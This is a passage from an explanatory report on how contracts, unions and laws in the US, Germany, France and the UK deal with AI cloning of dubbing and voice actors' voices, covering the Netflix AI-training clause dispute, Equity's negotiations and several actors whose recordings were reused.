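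They also lost some protection against cloned voices. If a company wanted to release a Korean series in English using clones of the Korean cast's voices, the older model contract would have required the union's consent because the clones would replace dubbing actors. The imported Hollywood terms give much weaker protection. The clones are not employment-based replicas, because the Korean actors did not work under a SAG-AFTRA contract. They do not seem to be independently created replicas either, because the actors were employed on the series in the same roles. The rules on synthetics do not apply because the voices belong to identifiable people. The case therefore appears to fall outside all three definitions, although it is the most obvious way for AI to replace an English dubbing actor.

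The union may have another argument, because both contracts state that their rates apply only to existing dubbing methods and that new methods are subject to negotiation. Under the older contract, actors could not be required to work with a new method until the two sides had agreed. The text of the 2023 contract breaks off mid-sentence before the point where that rule would appear.

Netflix has its own dubbing agreement with SAG-AFTRA. In 2022 it agreed to a three-hour minimum call, which SAG-AFTRA (2022) described as effectively a 50 per cent raise in dubbing minimums. The union's dubbing committee gave up the three-hour minimum two years later. The agreement takes its AI terms, including the translation exception, from the 2023 film and television contract, so the exception would still apply to Netflix's dubbing actors unless the agreement is changed to refer to the 2026 contract.

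The agreement with the dubbing companies runs until 31 December 2026, then continues from day to day until either side gives 60 days' notice.

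## Netflix and the German dubbing actors

The AI terms in Netflix's American dubbing agreement come from a contract written for Hollywood's film and television actors. In Germany, Netflix and the actors' union BFFS agreed on AI terms written for dubbing in 2025. These require an actor's separate consent for AI voices made from the actor's recordings, but also give Netflix general permission to use the recordings to improve its AI systems. When that permission appeared in individual contracts in January 2026, many actors refused to sign, and Netflix's dubbing studios began giving their parts to others.

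### A union and an association

BFFS, founded in 2006, describes itself as both a professional association and a union, and has more than 4,300 members from stage, film, television and voice work. The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), the association of German voice actors, had about 600 members in early 2026.

The union BFFS and other parties had already signed joint remuneration rules for dubbing with Netflix in December 2023. German copyright law provides for such agreements so that performers' associations can settle fair pay with the companies that use their work. This helps freelancers, whose bargaining over fees can otherwise breach competition law. The Netflix rules give dubbing actors further payments when a title is successful.

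VDS had no part in the AI terms that followed. In a statement quoted in Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing*, the association credited Netflix with being the first streaming service to address AI in its contracts, but objected that others had made the rules "over our heads".

### What BFFS and Netflix agreed

The text, BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), bears the date 30 April 2025, though the two sides seem to have signed it in June. Netflix has dubbing studios sign a standard form with each actor, called the Assignment of Rights Agreement or AOR. BFFS and Netflix agreed on paragraphs about AI to go into that form. They set three consent rules:

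- Digital editing needs no further consent as long as the dialogue stays essentially as it was in the script or as the actor recorded it. Routine changes to timing, pitch, tone and lip movement are free, and so are changes needed to sell the title in a particular market.
- A digital replica, which gives the impression of the actor's natural and recognisable voice, needs the actor's separate and express consent.
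- A synthetic voice, which sounds human but matches no real person, needs the same consent if the actor's recordings or voice went into making it.

The German rule on synthetic voices is unusually strong because it lets actors refuse the use of any voice made partly from their recordings, even if it resembles nobody. Under the 2025 contract, an American game company owes an actor nothing if a replica doesn't sound identifiably like that actor.

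The definitions of both kinds of AI voice cover only characters the actor was not hired to play. If an actress dubs one of two sisters in an American series, Netflix needs her consent before using a replica of her voice for the neighbour. Using the replica for an extra line by the sister falls under the editing rule instead. That rule requires consent when the dialogue departs substantially from the script. But the script can contain a line she never recorded, so a studio might argue that it could generate that line without her consent.

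BFFS and Netflix set no price for any of these uses. The union explained on its website that it left pay out because there were no reference points for a fair basic rate and it did not want to commit actors to a bad one, according to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026). A few reference points existed by then, such as the American game rate of one session fee for every 300 lines, but none came from German dubbing. Without a minimum, each actor whom Netflix asks for consent has to negotiate pay alone.

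The agreement does not guarantee that people will continue to do the dubbing, either. According to its preamble, Netflix has commissioned a great deal of German dubbing and intends to continue. Fontana (2026), in *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, reported that Till Völger, a BFFS board member, said Netflix had also given an assurance that it would not use fully automated dubbing, but that assurance is not in the agreement. Netflix could have a clone of an American actress speak German without breaking any of the three rules, unless German actors' recordings were used to make the clone.

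BFFS's *Ergänzung zu den Gemeinsamen Vergütungsregeln Serie / Film* (2025), a parallel agreement for screen actors, allows Netflix to adapt a German actor's lips and voice to a foreign language without separate consent, as the Hollywood studios could under their 2023 contract. BFFS therefore accepted, for its screen members, a technique that could take work from dubbing actors in other countries.

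### The permission that started the dispute

A more general paragraph follows the three consent rules. In it, the actor gives all the consents Netflix needs to use the recordings to work with powerful AI systems, optimise them, maintain and improve their quality, and continue using them "for its purposes". The paragraph does not use the word "training", but actors read it as permission to train because developers commonly improve a speech system by training it on more or better recordings.

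The union BFFS commissioned a review of Spirit Legal's opinion from Artur-Axel Wandtke, an emeritus professor of copyright law at Berlin's Humboldt University. In *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal*, Wandtke (2026) also accepts that the paragraph covers AI training, but says it covers only the development, optimisation and quality control of AI systems that Netflix uses, whether or not Netflix built them.

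From January 2026 the paragraph was clause 9 of the form that actors had to sign. The form gave Netflix its rights for at least 50 years with no additional pay, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*. In Germany, a performer's rights in a recording generally last 50 years from publication, so the grant would cover nearly all the time in which the actor has rights to sell.

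How much the actors concede in the clause depends on how it fits with the rule on synthetic voices, which it expressly leaves in force. Suppose Netflix trains a German speech model on recordings by 1,000 dubbing actors and then generates a voice for a minor character. All 1,000 contributed to that voice, so on a literal reading of the rule Netflix would need separate consent from each of them. Wandtke's summary of the rule supports this reading. The training permission would then be of little use for producing voices, though Netflix could still use the model for tasks such as matching speech to lip movements.

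Netflix could argue that a voice is made from an actor's recordings only if someone supplies them as the sample to imitate, not if a model is trained on thousands of hours of recordings. The agreement's strongest protection would then not apply to the most likely way of replacing minor voices. The text doesn't settle the point, and a breach would be as hard for an actor to detect as a breach of Italy's training ban. Fontana similarly observes that, under the law in general, a model trained on many good samples could produce a voice that affects every dubbing actor without violating anyone's personality rights.

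### The refusal and Netflix's letter

Vivien Faber, a dubbing actress, made the dispute public in January when she announced on social media that German voice actors had been refusing to work for Netflix since the start of the month. She warned that films and series would appear without German dubbing. According to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*, the refusal affected Netflix's originals and exclusive titles, for which the company commissions the dubbing itself. Licensed films often come with a German soundtrack.

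VDS backed the refusal. It demanded that consent to AI training be voluntary and not a condition of getting work, and told heise online that Netflix had ignored its repeated offers to negotiate. Patrick Winczewski, the German voice of Tom Cruise and Hugh Grant, worried that actors might receive none of the income from their voices. Magdalena Montasser, who dubs Jenna Ortega in *Wednesday*, explained on TikTok why she had refused.

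Netflix replied to the voice actors in a letter. According to Anna-Sophia Lumpe, who chairs VDS, the company put their concerns down to a misunderstanding of how it meant to use the recordings and invited the association to an informal discussion. Lumpe told Reuters that Netflix ended the letter by promising to show titles in Germany with German subtitles instead if the boycott continued. A Netflix spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the letter existed and said the company was taking the concerns seriously.

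Carrying out the warning about subtitles would have hurt Netflix too. Ranja Bonalana, a voice actress, told a German magazine in 2025 that Netflix did not want to dub when it entered the German market, and that its plan to release everything in the original language failed badly. By 2026, dubbing mattered to the company well beyond Germany, since titles in languages other than English made up more than a third of all Netflix viewing.

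Netflix told Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian broadcaster, that it did not plan to automate voices without explicit consent and would discuss any such step beforehand. Actors asked to sign for 50 years have reason to look at what the clause permits, because those plans could change. Netflix did not answer Fontana's question of why it needed general consent to free training if it had no plans for automated dubbing.

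The dubbing directors' association sided with Netflix, apparently because it thought the safeguards sufficient. In February, media outlets expected further talks. These took place, but by September TV Wunschliste's *Synchronsprecher vs. Netflix* reported no end in sight to the conflict, mainly because Netflix refused to remove the clause.

### The Spirit Legal opinion

VDS commissioned the law firm Spirit Legal to examine the form. In an opinion dated 9 February 2026, the firm advised actors not to sign. According to heise online, it objected to the form under several branches of German and European law.

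The firm argued that clause 9 was invalid under copyright law because it did not name a clearly defined type of use. It also thought the clause was general enough to undermine the consent rules for replicas and edited recordings.

Spirit Legal also objected to the form under the law on standard terms, which lets German courts strike out unfair conditions that one side drafts for use in many contracts. The firm said the form made actors waive rights to information that cannot legally be waived. The form also made them give up the right to seek interim court orders, which an actor who discovers a clone would want most, since a full case can take years. Disputes would go to confidential arbitration, so one actor's success would not help the next. The firm also criticised the single lump sum for not distinguishing between uses.

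The data protection argument concerns consent, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation says people must give freely and be able to withdraw. Actors had to accept the whole form or lose the work. The firm added that nobody can fully delete voice data from an AI system, so a right to withdraw would mean little in practice.

Even if Spirit Legal is right on all of this, each actor who signs would have to sue Netflix at their own expense to get out of the invalid clauses. No German court had yet ruled on AI clauses in dubbing contracts.

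### The union's reply

BFFS was drawn into the argument because Netflix had taken the disputed paragraph from the union's own agreement. Spirit Legal had written that the negotiators misunderstood the paragraph's lack of transparency. In a press statement reported in heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*, BFFS called the opinion a dubious basis for pressing insecure actors to refuse contracts. It said those who refused would lose their roles, their fees and their share of the extra payments for successful titles. The union also called it short-sighted to believe that boycotts could stop AI. It quoted members who supported the agreement, among them Marcus Off, a German voice of Johnny Depp, who said that Netflix would have no AI rules without it.

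Wandtke's review answered Spirit Legal point by point. He mainly argued that German copyright law does not invalidate a clause for being vague. Courts interpret such a clause instead, and read it narrowly when in doubt. He relied on a Federal Court of Justice ruling reported in 2014, in a case brought by an association of dubbing actors that later became part of BFFS. The court had refused to strike down contract terms merely because they transferred more rights than the job required. Wandtke also found that several rulings cited in the opinion did not support it. For instance, Spirit Legal had argued that recording a voice takes it out of the speaker's control, but the case it cited was about the publication of a photograph of a celebrity serving a prison sentence.

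Wandtke reads the agreement's rules on editing in the actors' favour. Software may adjust timing or shorten a line slightly, but he thinks a studio that replaces a recorded performance with synthetic speech has gone beyond editing and needs consent. An actress could use that reading against a studio that generated a scripted line she never recorded. He also considers the consent rule for unrecognisable synthetic voices stronger than current German law and, as far as he can see, than the laws and proposals of other countries.

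Wandtke's defence of clause 9 was meant to reassure members, but it implies that if the clause is valid and covers training, an actor who signs it cannot count on a court to cancel it later. Refusing to sign is therefore the surest way to withhold consent. Spirit Legal's view also favours not signing, because it considers the clause void but thinks actors would have to prove this one by one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the consent rules for AI voices are worth the training permission that came with them. Wandtke concedes that the law has yet to settle how to define AI training as a type of use.

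VDS members objected that Wandtke sits on the BFFS advisory board. The union told heise online that the board takes no instructions and has no role in contract decisions, and that Wandtke had not taken part in the Netflix negotiations, even as an adviser. Spirit Legal was working for the other side, so neither opinion is disinterested.

### Pumuckl's voice

By then German families had already heard a well-known AI-altered voice. Pumuckl, a red-haired goblin who lives with a Munich carpenter, has been a children's favourite since the 1960s, when the actor Hans Clarin began voicing him on the radio. Clarin died in 2005. For a new series in 2023, the comedian Maxi Schafroth played the part, and software altered his voice to sound like Clarin's. Because this was voice conversion, a living actor was still hired to give the performance.

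The BFFS agreement does not apply to the series, which Netflix did not make. The agreement also does not specify who may consent after an actor dies, so it would not have answered the question this case raises. German law gives heirs limited control over a dead actor's voice. According to Wandtke, courts protect the commercial value of a person's voice for only ten years after death, although protection of the person's dignity can last longer. For Clarin, the ten years ended in 2015, before the new series.

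The recordings are protected for longer, because a performer's rights last 50 years from publication. So Clarin's work on the television series of the 1980s was still protected when the producers needed a model of his voice. Whatever they agreed with his heirs, permission to use those recordings would have mattered more in law than any right to his voice. A company that acquires an actor's recordings by contract for 50 years can therefore decide what happens to the voice long after the heirs have lost their own claim.

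### New voices and missing soundtracks

The boycott's most visible effect was that familiar characters changed voices. In *Stranger Things: Tales From '85*, an animated spin-off, other actors replaced Peter Flechtner as Hopper and Carlotta Pahl as Eleven. Viewers complained under the trailer on YouTube, and the credits named nobody for the German dubbing. In the fourth season of *Lupin*, the French crime series, Omar Sy and Ludivine Sagnier were due to lose their usual German voices, Sascha Rotermund and Anne Helm. Rotermund and Helm were reportedly refusing to sign the form, along with two other members of the German cast.

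Peters (2026) reports in *Netflix schafft sich ab* that by late November Netflix had replaced the German voices in series including *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*. Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until she refused the clause, according to TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix*.

Missing German soundtracks were rarer. Schock (2026) reported in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* that several Netflix originals had come out without German audio, but did not name them. In September, TV Wunschliste reported small gaps in dubbing and no public outcry so far. Netflix had therefore not needed to carry out its warning about subtitles on a large scale.

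Nobody has published a count of who signed. Lumpe said in February that a large majority were refusing, and VDS later estimated the share at two thirds, which no outsider has checked. TV Wunschliste reported that numerous actors had signed. Both accounts could be accurate, because studios could still cast most Netflix titles if one actor in three was willing to work for the company. If most of the best-known actors refuse, Netflix loses some familiar voices, but production can continue unless the remaining actors refuse too.

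Actors who refused could look for work elsewhere. Fontana wrote in February that Netflix was the only major studio forcing such a clause on dubbing actors. That made it easier to keep refusing, but it may also have made it easier for actors who needed the Netflix work to take the vacant parts.

### Complaints, a pay rise and a lawsuit

In September VDS took the dispute to two public authorities. It asked the Federal Cartel Office to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market power, since many actors felt economically forced to sign. Lumpe added that the actors might be helping to build systems that would make their own work unnecessary. The Irish competition authority had once treated voice actors' agreed fees as an offence, whereas VDS was trying to use competition law against Netflix. The case could be weakened by the fact that other clients had no such clause, which suggests that actors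 could find work elsewhere.

With the association's support, several actors also complained to Berlin's data protection commissioner. According to *Netflix unter Druck* (Hesse, 2026), VDS doubts that consent to AI training is voluntary, and older recordings could also be relevant under data protection law. It is unclear whether either authority has opened formal proceedings.

Meanwhile, BFFS kept bargaining, and in November it announced better pay from Netflix starting on 1 January 2027. Schock, citing the trade service DWDL, reported that the annual pool for further payments will grow from 475,000 to 750,000 euros, with 82.5 per cent going to series. The money goes to the 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films of each year. Netflix will also pay employer contributions to a broadcasting pension fund for dubbing it commissions itself.

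The 15 series will share 618,750 euros, an average of 41,250 each. The most successful one will earn about 71,000 euros, or 1,420 per actor if 50 actors split it equally. That is useful but modest for one of the year's biggest hits, and actors who refuse the AI clause will not normally receive it because they no longer get the jobs. The new deal does not cover training and leaves the 2025 AI terms in force, so the clause was unchanged at the end of the year.

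Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa and Mahershala Ali, plans to take Netflix to court. He had asked the company what data it held on him, and its answer allegedly shows that it had already trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge. His lawyer said that nobody had asked Klemm or paid him, according to a report by the dpa news agency on BÖRSE ONLINE. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, is supporting the case and expected to file it by the end of 2026. Netflix did not comment on the planned lawsuit but said that its use of AI complied with the law.

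Klemm's claim concerns training that took place before he was asked to agree to anything, so a court might decide it without ruling on clause 9, but the result would still affect everyone who has signed or refused. Actors who accept clause 9 consent only as far as Netflix needs their consent, so the company can still argue that it needs none, for instance because European copyright law allows text and data mining. If a court accepted that argument and also rejected Klemm's privacy claims, refusing to sign would not keep an actor's recordings out of Netflix's systems. If Klemm wins, Netflix will need permission from the actors it has recorded, and those who refused to sign will be able to charge for it.

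## Campaigns for AI terms in France and the United Kingdom

French and British performers campaigned in public while their unions were still negotiating, whereas in Germany the union BFFS agreed AI terms with Netflix before the public argument began. The French performers wanted a rule that human actors must do the dubbing. The British performers concentrated on digital replicas and AI training, and in November 2026 their campaign led to an offer covering film and television.

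### Sylvester Stallone's French voice

For nearly fifty years Alain Dorval was the French voice of Sylvester Stallone, including in the Rocky and Rambo films. He died in February 2024. Lumiere Ventures, which had bought the French rights to Stallone's thriller *Armor*, hired a new actor to dub him. It also asked the voice company ElevenLabs whether software could recreate Dorval's voice.

ElevenLabs said in a statement that it worked with Dorval's family to transform the existing recording. This appears to be voice conversion, the technique behind Pumuckl's new voice in Germany. The family took part without payment. If the result was not good enough, the film would come out with the ordinary dub, and the family would decide whether and how anyone used the AI version.

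ElevenLabs had already announced on X, on 10 January 2025, that it had recreated Dorval's voice. *When Sylvester Stallone’s French dubbing artist died, AI recreated his voice* (Guy, 2025) reports that his daughter Aurore Bergé, then France's minister for gender equality, replied that she had agreed only to "a trial" and had never approved the publication. She added that her father would not have approved it in that form either. ElevenLabs deleted the post and later described the recreation as still planned. The cloned voice had also appeared in a trailer, according to Journal.lu's *When AI brings voices back to life*.

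Both sides agreed that the family had the final say over the film, but they differed over publicity. Bergé said the agreement guaranteed her and her mother final approval before any "use or publication", according to Slator's *Off-Screen Drama Pits AI Dubbing Against French Voice Actors*. ElevenLabs wrote only about the dub. A contract that does not mention demonstrations and trailers can let a company publish a clone before the people who must approve it have decided.

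Michel Vigné, who had dubbed Stallone before, was to voice him in the French release, so the family's veto seems to have worked. But the family included a government minister whose complaint made international news, and few families of dead actors could draw that much attention.

Jimmy Shuman, whom Slator describes as a representative of the French actors' guild, called the cloning a "provocation" because the union was negotiating limits on AI in dubbing at the time.

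### A decree from 1961

French voice actors formed a collective called TouchePasMaVF, roughly "hands off my French version". More than 150,000 people signed its petition, and supporters demonstrated in Paris. Delphine Lingemann, a centrist member of the National Assembly, put the actors' case to the culture minister in a written question published on 20 May 2025.

A decree of 7 June 1961 requires distributors to have foreign films for the French market dubbed in France. According to Lingemann, in *Protection des comédiens de doublage face à l'intelligence artificielle*, the decree does not specify that people must do the dubbing. A foreign studio with premises in France could generate the voices there and still comply. The actors wanted the government to amend the decree to require professional actors and rule out synthetic voices.

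This went further than anything the Italian, American or German unions had obtained, because it would protect the job as well as the voice.

As Lingemann describes it, the decree covers cinema films, so a series made for a streaming service might escape the rule. An outright ban would also stop French actors from licensing their own replicas for dubbing. It is unclear how the rule would apply to *Armor*, where a human actor recorded the whole part before software changed his voice. Lingemann cited the clone of Dorval's voice as an example of machines replacing human voices, but Stallone's French dub would have needed an actor with or without the clone.

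The ministry replied on 10 June. It called the actors' concerns legitimate but did not say whether it would amend the decree. It pointed instead to several measures already under way:

- The CNC, the national film agency, had studied the use of AI in the industry and planned a separate note on dubbing for 2025.
- The ministry was encouraging talks between the professionals concerned and had met representatives of the dubbing trade several times.
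- The EU's AI Act requires the marking of AI-generated content. It also requires AI developers to have a policy on respecting copyright, including performers' rights, and to publish a summary of their training sources.
- The government's advisory council on copyright was examining how to put the transparency rule into practice and how developers might pay for the cultural works their models use.

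Marking would let viewers know they were hearing a synthetic voice, which matters if they are prepared to avoid it, but it gives the actor no right to refuse. An actor might learn from a summary of training sources that a collection of dubbed films was used to train a model, but the summary is unlikely to identify individual voices.

In April 2026 Christophe Bex, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked in *Encadrer l'utilisation de l'IA pour les professions de doublage* whether the government would pass a law guaranteeing performers prior, explicit and paid consent for any use of their voice or image. He also asked what financial support it would give the people affected. Unions elsewhere had bargained for consent and pay, so such a law would have brought France closer to the foreign contracts than a ban on synthetic dubbing would. It is unclear whether the government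 has replied.

It is also unclear whether the French dubbing agreements contained AI terms by December 2026. The union was negotiating them in January 2025, and the ministry was still encouraging talks that June. Bex's question suggests that any terms in force by the following spring did not guarantee consent and pay across the industry.

### What viewers told Ifop

On the day the *Journal officiel* printed Lingemann's question, the polling company Ifop published a survey for Les Voix, an association of French voice actors. Ifop had questioned 1,000 people online on 9 and 10 April 2025, using quotas to make the sample representative of the country.

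In Ifop's *Comédiens de doublage* (2025), 74 per cent of respondents preferred to watch films and series dubbed into French. If AI replaced dubbing actors, 86 per cent thought it would destroy a French cultural skill, and 82 per cent thought it could never convey the same emotions. The survey also found that 73 per cent said they were ready to boycott a film or series with AI-generated voices.

The boycott figure warrants some caution because an association campaigning for a ban paid for the survey, and respondents could promise a boycott without having to follow through. When Netflix changed the German voices of well-known characters in 2026, some viewers complained online but there was little wider protest. The comparison is imperfect because the replacements were human. French viewers would also have to know that a voice was synthetic before they could boycott it.

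In the survey, 87 per cent of people aged 65 and over preferred dubbing, against 55 per cent of those under 35. It doesn't show whether younger viewers will come to prefer dubbing as they get older. If they don't, streaming services will have less to fear each year from a dispute over French voices.

Les Voix and the collective called for a ban on AI in dubbing and warned that AI threatened more than 15,000 direct jobs in the Paris region. The same press release gives a total of 9,934 dubbing workers in 2024 (7,006 freelance and 2,928 permanent) and does not fully explain the difference. The 15,000 may include other staff at the 110 companies concerned.

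Employment fell by 579 people, or 5.5 per cent, between 2023 and 2024. AI is one possible reason, but the American strikes of 2023 also delayed productions that French studios would otherwise have dubbed a few months later.

### The British vote on scanning

Equity, the British performers' union, negotiates minimum terms for film and television with Pact, the trade body for most of the country's production companies. Their agreements dated from 2021, before generative AI was a practical concern for most producers. After 18 months of talks on new agreements, Equity asked members who had worked under the 2021 ones whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure adequate AI protections.

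The union announced the result on 18 December 2025. Screen Daily reported that 7,746 actors, stunt performers and dancers were eligible to vote. Turnout was 75.1 per cent, and 99.6 per cent of voters said yes, which means that about 5,800 people voted and about two dozen of them disagreed.

The indicative ballot tested members' opinion but gave them no legal protection for refusing. Equity would have needed a second, statutory ballot for that. Some news coverage made the vote sound more final than it was, including a report headlined *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns*.

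Threatening to refuse a scan made sense for screen actors, because producers scan performers mainly for productions with special effects, where a refusal could hold up expensive work. The threat was of little use to voice actors, who cannot do their job without recording the few seconds of speech that cloning software needs.

By then the two sides had already made significant progress on replicas, according to the same report, and Pact's note on the ballot, *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* (Rumney, 2025), called the negotiations constructive overall. Training was harder to agree on. Equity wanted to stop producers, content owners and anyone else from training AI on performers' data without informed consent. Pact replied that it had offered terms consistent with those in other countries. It thought "future-facing" protections were difficult to agree on when the future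 was so uncertain.

Uncertainty is a reason to word terms carefully, but it also explains why the union did not want to wait. The 2021 terms had stayed in force while AI voice cloning arrived, and the next agreement would also bind performers for several years.

### The American contract as a minimum

Pact's argument about other countries became more useful to Equity in June 2026, when SAG-AFTRA's members ratified their new film and television contract. Equity said its members would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", The Canary (2026) reported. The contract terms most relevant to voices were the new consent rule for cloned translations and the coverage of replicas made without a scan.

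Paul W. Fleming, Equity's general secretary, called the American terms a minimum. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*, he expected Pact and the streaming services to propose a package that met those terms on scanning, consent, data security, pay and a commitment to favour human performances. He also argued that if American standards were acceptable on AI, producers should accept royalties equivalent to the American ones where the British agreements offered less.

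This was effective bargaining because some of the same companies make programmes in both the United States and the United Kingdom. A streaming service that has agreed to ask for consent in one country will struggle to argue that asking is impractical in the other. Equity did not need to design the rules from scratch or predict what AI would be able to do by 2029.

In December, Fleming had wanted terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" what the Americans won after their 2023 strike, but the American contract was more useful in arguing for equal terms than for better ones. It gave Equity very little support for its most important demand, on training, because the American studios had agreed only to notify SAG-AFTRA of certain paid licences.

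Equity also had a small domestic precedent by then. In June its members approved an agreement with TAC, the trade body for independent television producers in Wales, for programmes that the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C commissions. Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reported the vote. The agreement requires producers to get informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

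### The offer of November 2026

Equity and Pact announced their offer in mid-November. It covers featured artists and stunt performers. Equity gave almost 8,000 members until noon on 30 November to vote and recommended that they accept. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) quotes Fleming's claim that the offer contained "the best AI provisions in the business".

The replica terms, which EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) took from the Guardian's reporting, are close to the American ones:

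- Performers receive payment when a producer uses their replica.
- A producer needs permission for each project. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) contrasts this with "blanket consent", where one signature would cover everything.
- Only people with a legitimate business need may have access to a replica.
- During a strike, producers may not use a replica for anything that requires the performer's consent.

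The access and strike rules follow the SAG-AFTRA contract almost word for word, which makes it hard to say how much the December vote achieved. Talks on replicas were already going well when the vote took place, and the American settlement improved the terms on offer soon afterwards. The vote may still have persuaded Pact that it could not settle for less.

Equity told members that the offer contains no explicit protection against the use of their performances to train AI, although the union had asked for informed consent throughout the negotiations. If members accepted the offer, the agreement will run from January 2027 through December 2029, and producers and performers would probably have to settle any disputes over AI training during that time under general law or individual contracts.

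Members could not vote on the AI terms separately, so anyone unhappy about AI training would have had to vote against the whole package. The package raises minimum fees for films with budgets above £50 million by 24.1 per cent over three years, including 17 per cent in the first, and television fees by 9 per cent. It also shortens the period of television use that the agreement covers from 15 years to 10, so performers start receiving secondary payments sooner. The result of the ballot is unclear.

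It is also unclear how large the replica payment is and whether British actors get the American right to refuse a cloned translation. Either could matter to voice actors who work in British film and television. These agreements do not cover most voice-over for games, advertising and audiobooks.

### A right against everyone

On the day the ballot closed, Equity published an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to create "personality rights". The signatories included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and Judi Dench. Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed, while the Guardian put the number at more than two dozen, presumably counting only the well-known ones. These rights would let people object to unauthorised AI replicas of their appearance, voice, mannerisms or movement, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica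 rights* (2026). They would protect politicians and the public as well as performers.

A law of this kind could reach companies that have signed no union contract, such as websites selling clones of cartoon voices.

Copyright and data protection law already give performers some protection, so the signatories exaggerated when they wrote that there are currently "no protections in place". In its own petition on the subject, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, Equity complains that nobody properly enforces these laws. British law does lack a general right to one's image, as a government report acknowledged, so performers have to rely on rules written for other purposes.

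In its report on copyright and AI, the government had already dropped its preference for a system that would have required rights holders to opt out, and had promised to explore a new right over digital replicas or personality. In *The government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday*, BECS welcomed both steps on behalf of the actors it works for. MLex has also reported plans for a consultation on the risks of replicas.

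The definition would matter to voice actors because a right that protects only a recognisable person may not cover an actor's character voices. The "objectively identifiable" test in the American game contract can exclude such voices too.

### Children's voices

In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, whose members represent child actors, published an open letter about AI clauses in contracts for child voice actors. More than 900 people signed it within days, according to *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026). The agents complained that "a major studio" with an international children's franchise was refusing to remove such a clause from its contracts for a long-running animated series.

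Their main argument was that a child's voice should not become "a permanent commercial asset" before the child is old enough to consent. Adults can misjudge a contract, but they make the decision themselves, whereas a parent who signs for a seven-year-old is deciding what a company may do with that voice when the child is thirty.

Studios have a commercial motive for wanting the clause. Children's voices change, so a long-running cartoon has to keep recasting characters who never grow up. A replica could keep a character's voice the same age for as long as the series lasts. That would spare the studio the recasting, and it would take away parts that give many young performers their start.

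Requiring permission for each project, as in the Pact offer, might not solve this even if the agreement covered the series. A cartoon that runs for fifteen years could count as a single project, so the parent's first signature could cover all of it. A better rule for children would make consent expire after a fixed time or let the performer withdraw it at eighteen. It is unclear exactly what the studio's clause allowed, or whether the studio has since changed it.

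### The "Galaxy" casting

Equity issued its warning about a video game on 23 October 2026, while still finishing the Pact deal. Under the casting notice, for a game listed as "Galaxy", performers would assign all their rights to the publisher for a single fee. The terms expressly included "AI/LLM Training and Speech Model Usage".

Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (2026) explains that, in practice, the publisher could train a speech model on the actor's recordings, probably one that produces a recognisable copy of the voice, and the actor would own no part of it. The publisher could use the copy instead of paying for sessions, reuse it in sequels or in film and television versions of the game, and have it express views that the actor would have refused to record.

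Under the American game contract, a company owes an actor at least $3,882 at late 2026 rates when a replica speaks 900 lines in a sequel. Under the "Galaxy" terms, the actor would get nothing beyond the original fee, however many sequels followed. The terms were also much broader than the clause German actors were refusing from Netflix, which left separate consent rules for replicas in place.

Equity warned that each performer or agent who accepted such terms without negotiating would weaken the industry's resistance to AI. This is probably right, but refusing is hard for an actor who needs the job and suspects that somebody else will take it. A collective agreement binds the employer, so no actor has to refuse alone. Equity had signed one with OMUK, a London voice studio, in December 2021, according to Game Worker Solidarity's *Collective agreement between Equity and voice acting studio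 in the UK* (2021). Britain seems to have no such agreement binding the large game publishers, so Equity could advise its members against the "Galaxy" terms but could not tell the publisher that it had broken an agreement.

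## Voice actors with no collective agreement to rely on

Actors who saw the "Galaxy" casting notice could at least see that the publisher wanted AI rights. Many others signed away broad rights in their recordings before they had any reason to think about AI, and no union contract limited what the buyer could do with them. Some never gave permission for a clone and had to rely on courts, regulators or public embarrassment to stop it.

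### Contracts older than cloning

Greg Marston, a British voice actor, recorded a session for IBM and gave the company permission to use it, assuming that listeners would hear only the words he had spoken. Years later he recognised his own voice in "Connor", an AI voice on the Wimbledon tennis website. According to Tech Newsday's *AI voice cloning threatens livelihoods of voice actors, others*, IBM had sold his recordings to websites that use them to make synthetic voices. The article dates the session to 2003, while other accounts date it to 2005. Mike Cooper in 2016 and Remie Clarke in 2020 also signed away broad rights in their recordings before voice cloning became cheap.

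At the time of Marston's session, speech software mostly joined short pieces of recorded speech, so a company needed many hours of audio to make one rather stiff voice. The same recordings can now train a system that sounds like the actor. Contracts often covered this new use, even though the actors' fees reflected the old technology.

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, describe such a contract. They interviewed 20 professional voice actors in the United States, one of whom had been the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. The company paid him for one session, plus a yearly fee for not working for its competitors. His contract allowed use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". The company then rented the voice to other firms, which used it in commercials,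 explainer videos and a video game, and he received no further pay. He learned of this from his daughter and a friend.

He regretted not having asked a lawyer to read the contract. He told the researchers that he had since renegotiated for more money, but the female voice of the same assistant reportedly earns far more, about $250,000 a year. In their summary of the case, the researchers list the renegotiation as a failure. An actor in his position can argue that neither side had cloning in mind, but the company can point to the phrase "now known or unknown".

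### Two jobs on Fiverr

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York, had not sold broad rights to anyone. They allege that the AI company Lovo got their recordings by misdescribing the job. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the ruling on Lovo's request to dismiss their lawsuit, sets out their account. The judge had to presume their account true at that stage, so no court has yet tested it.

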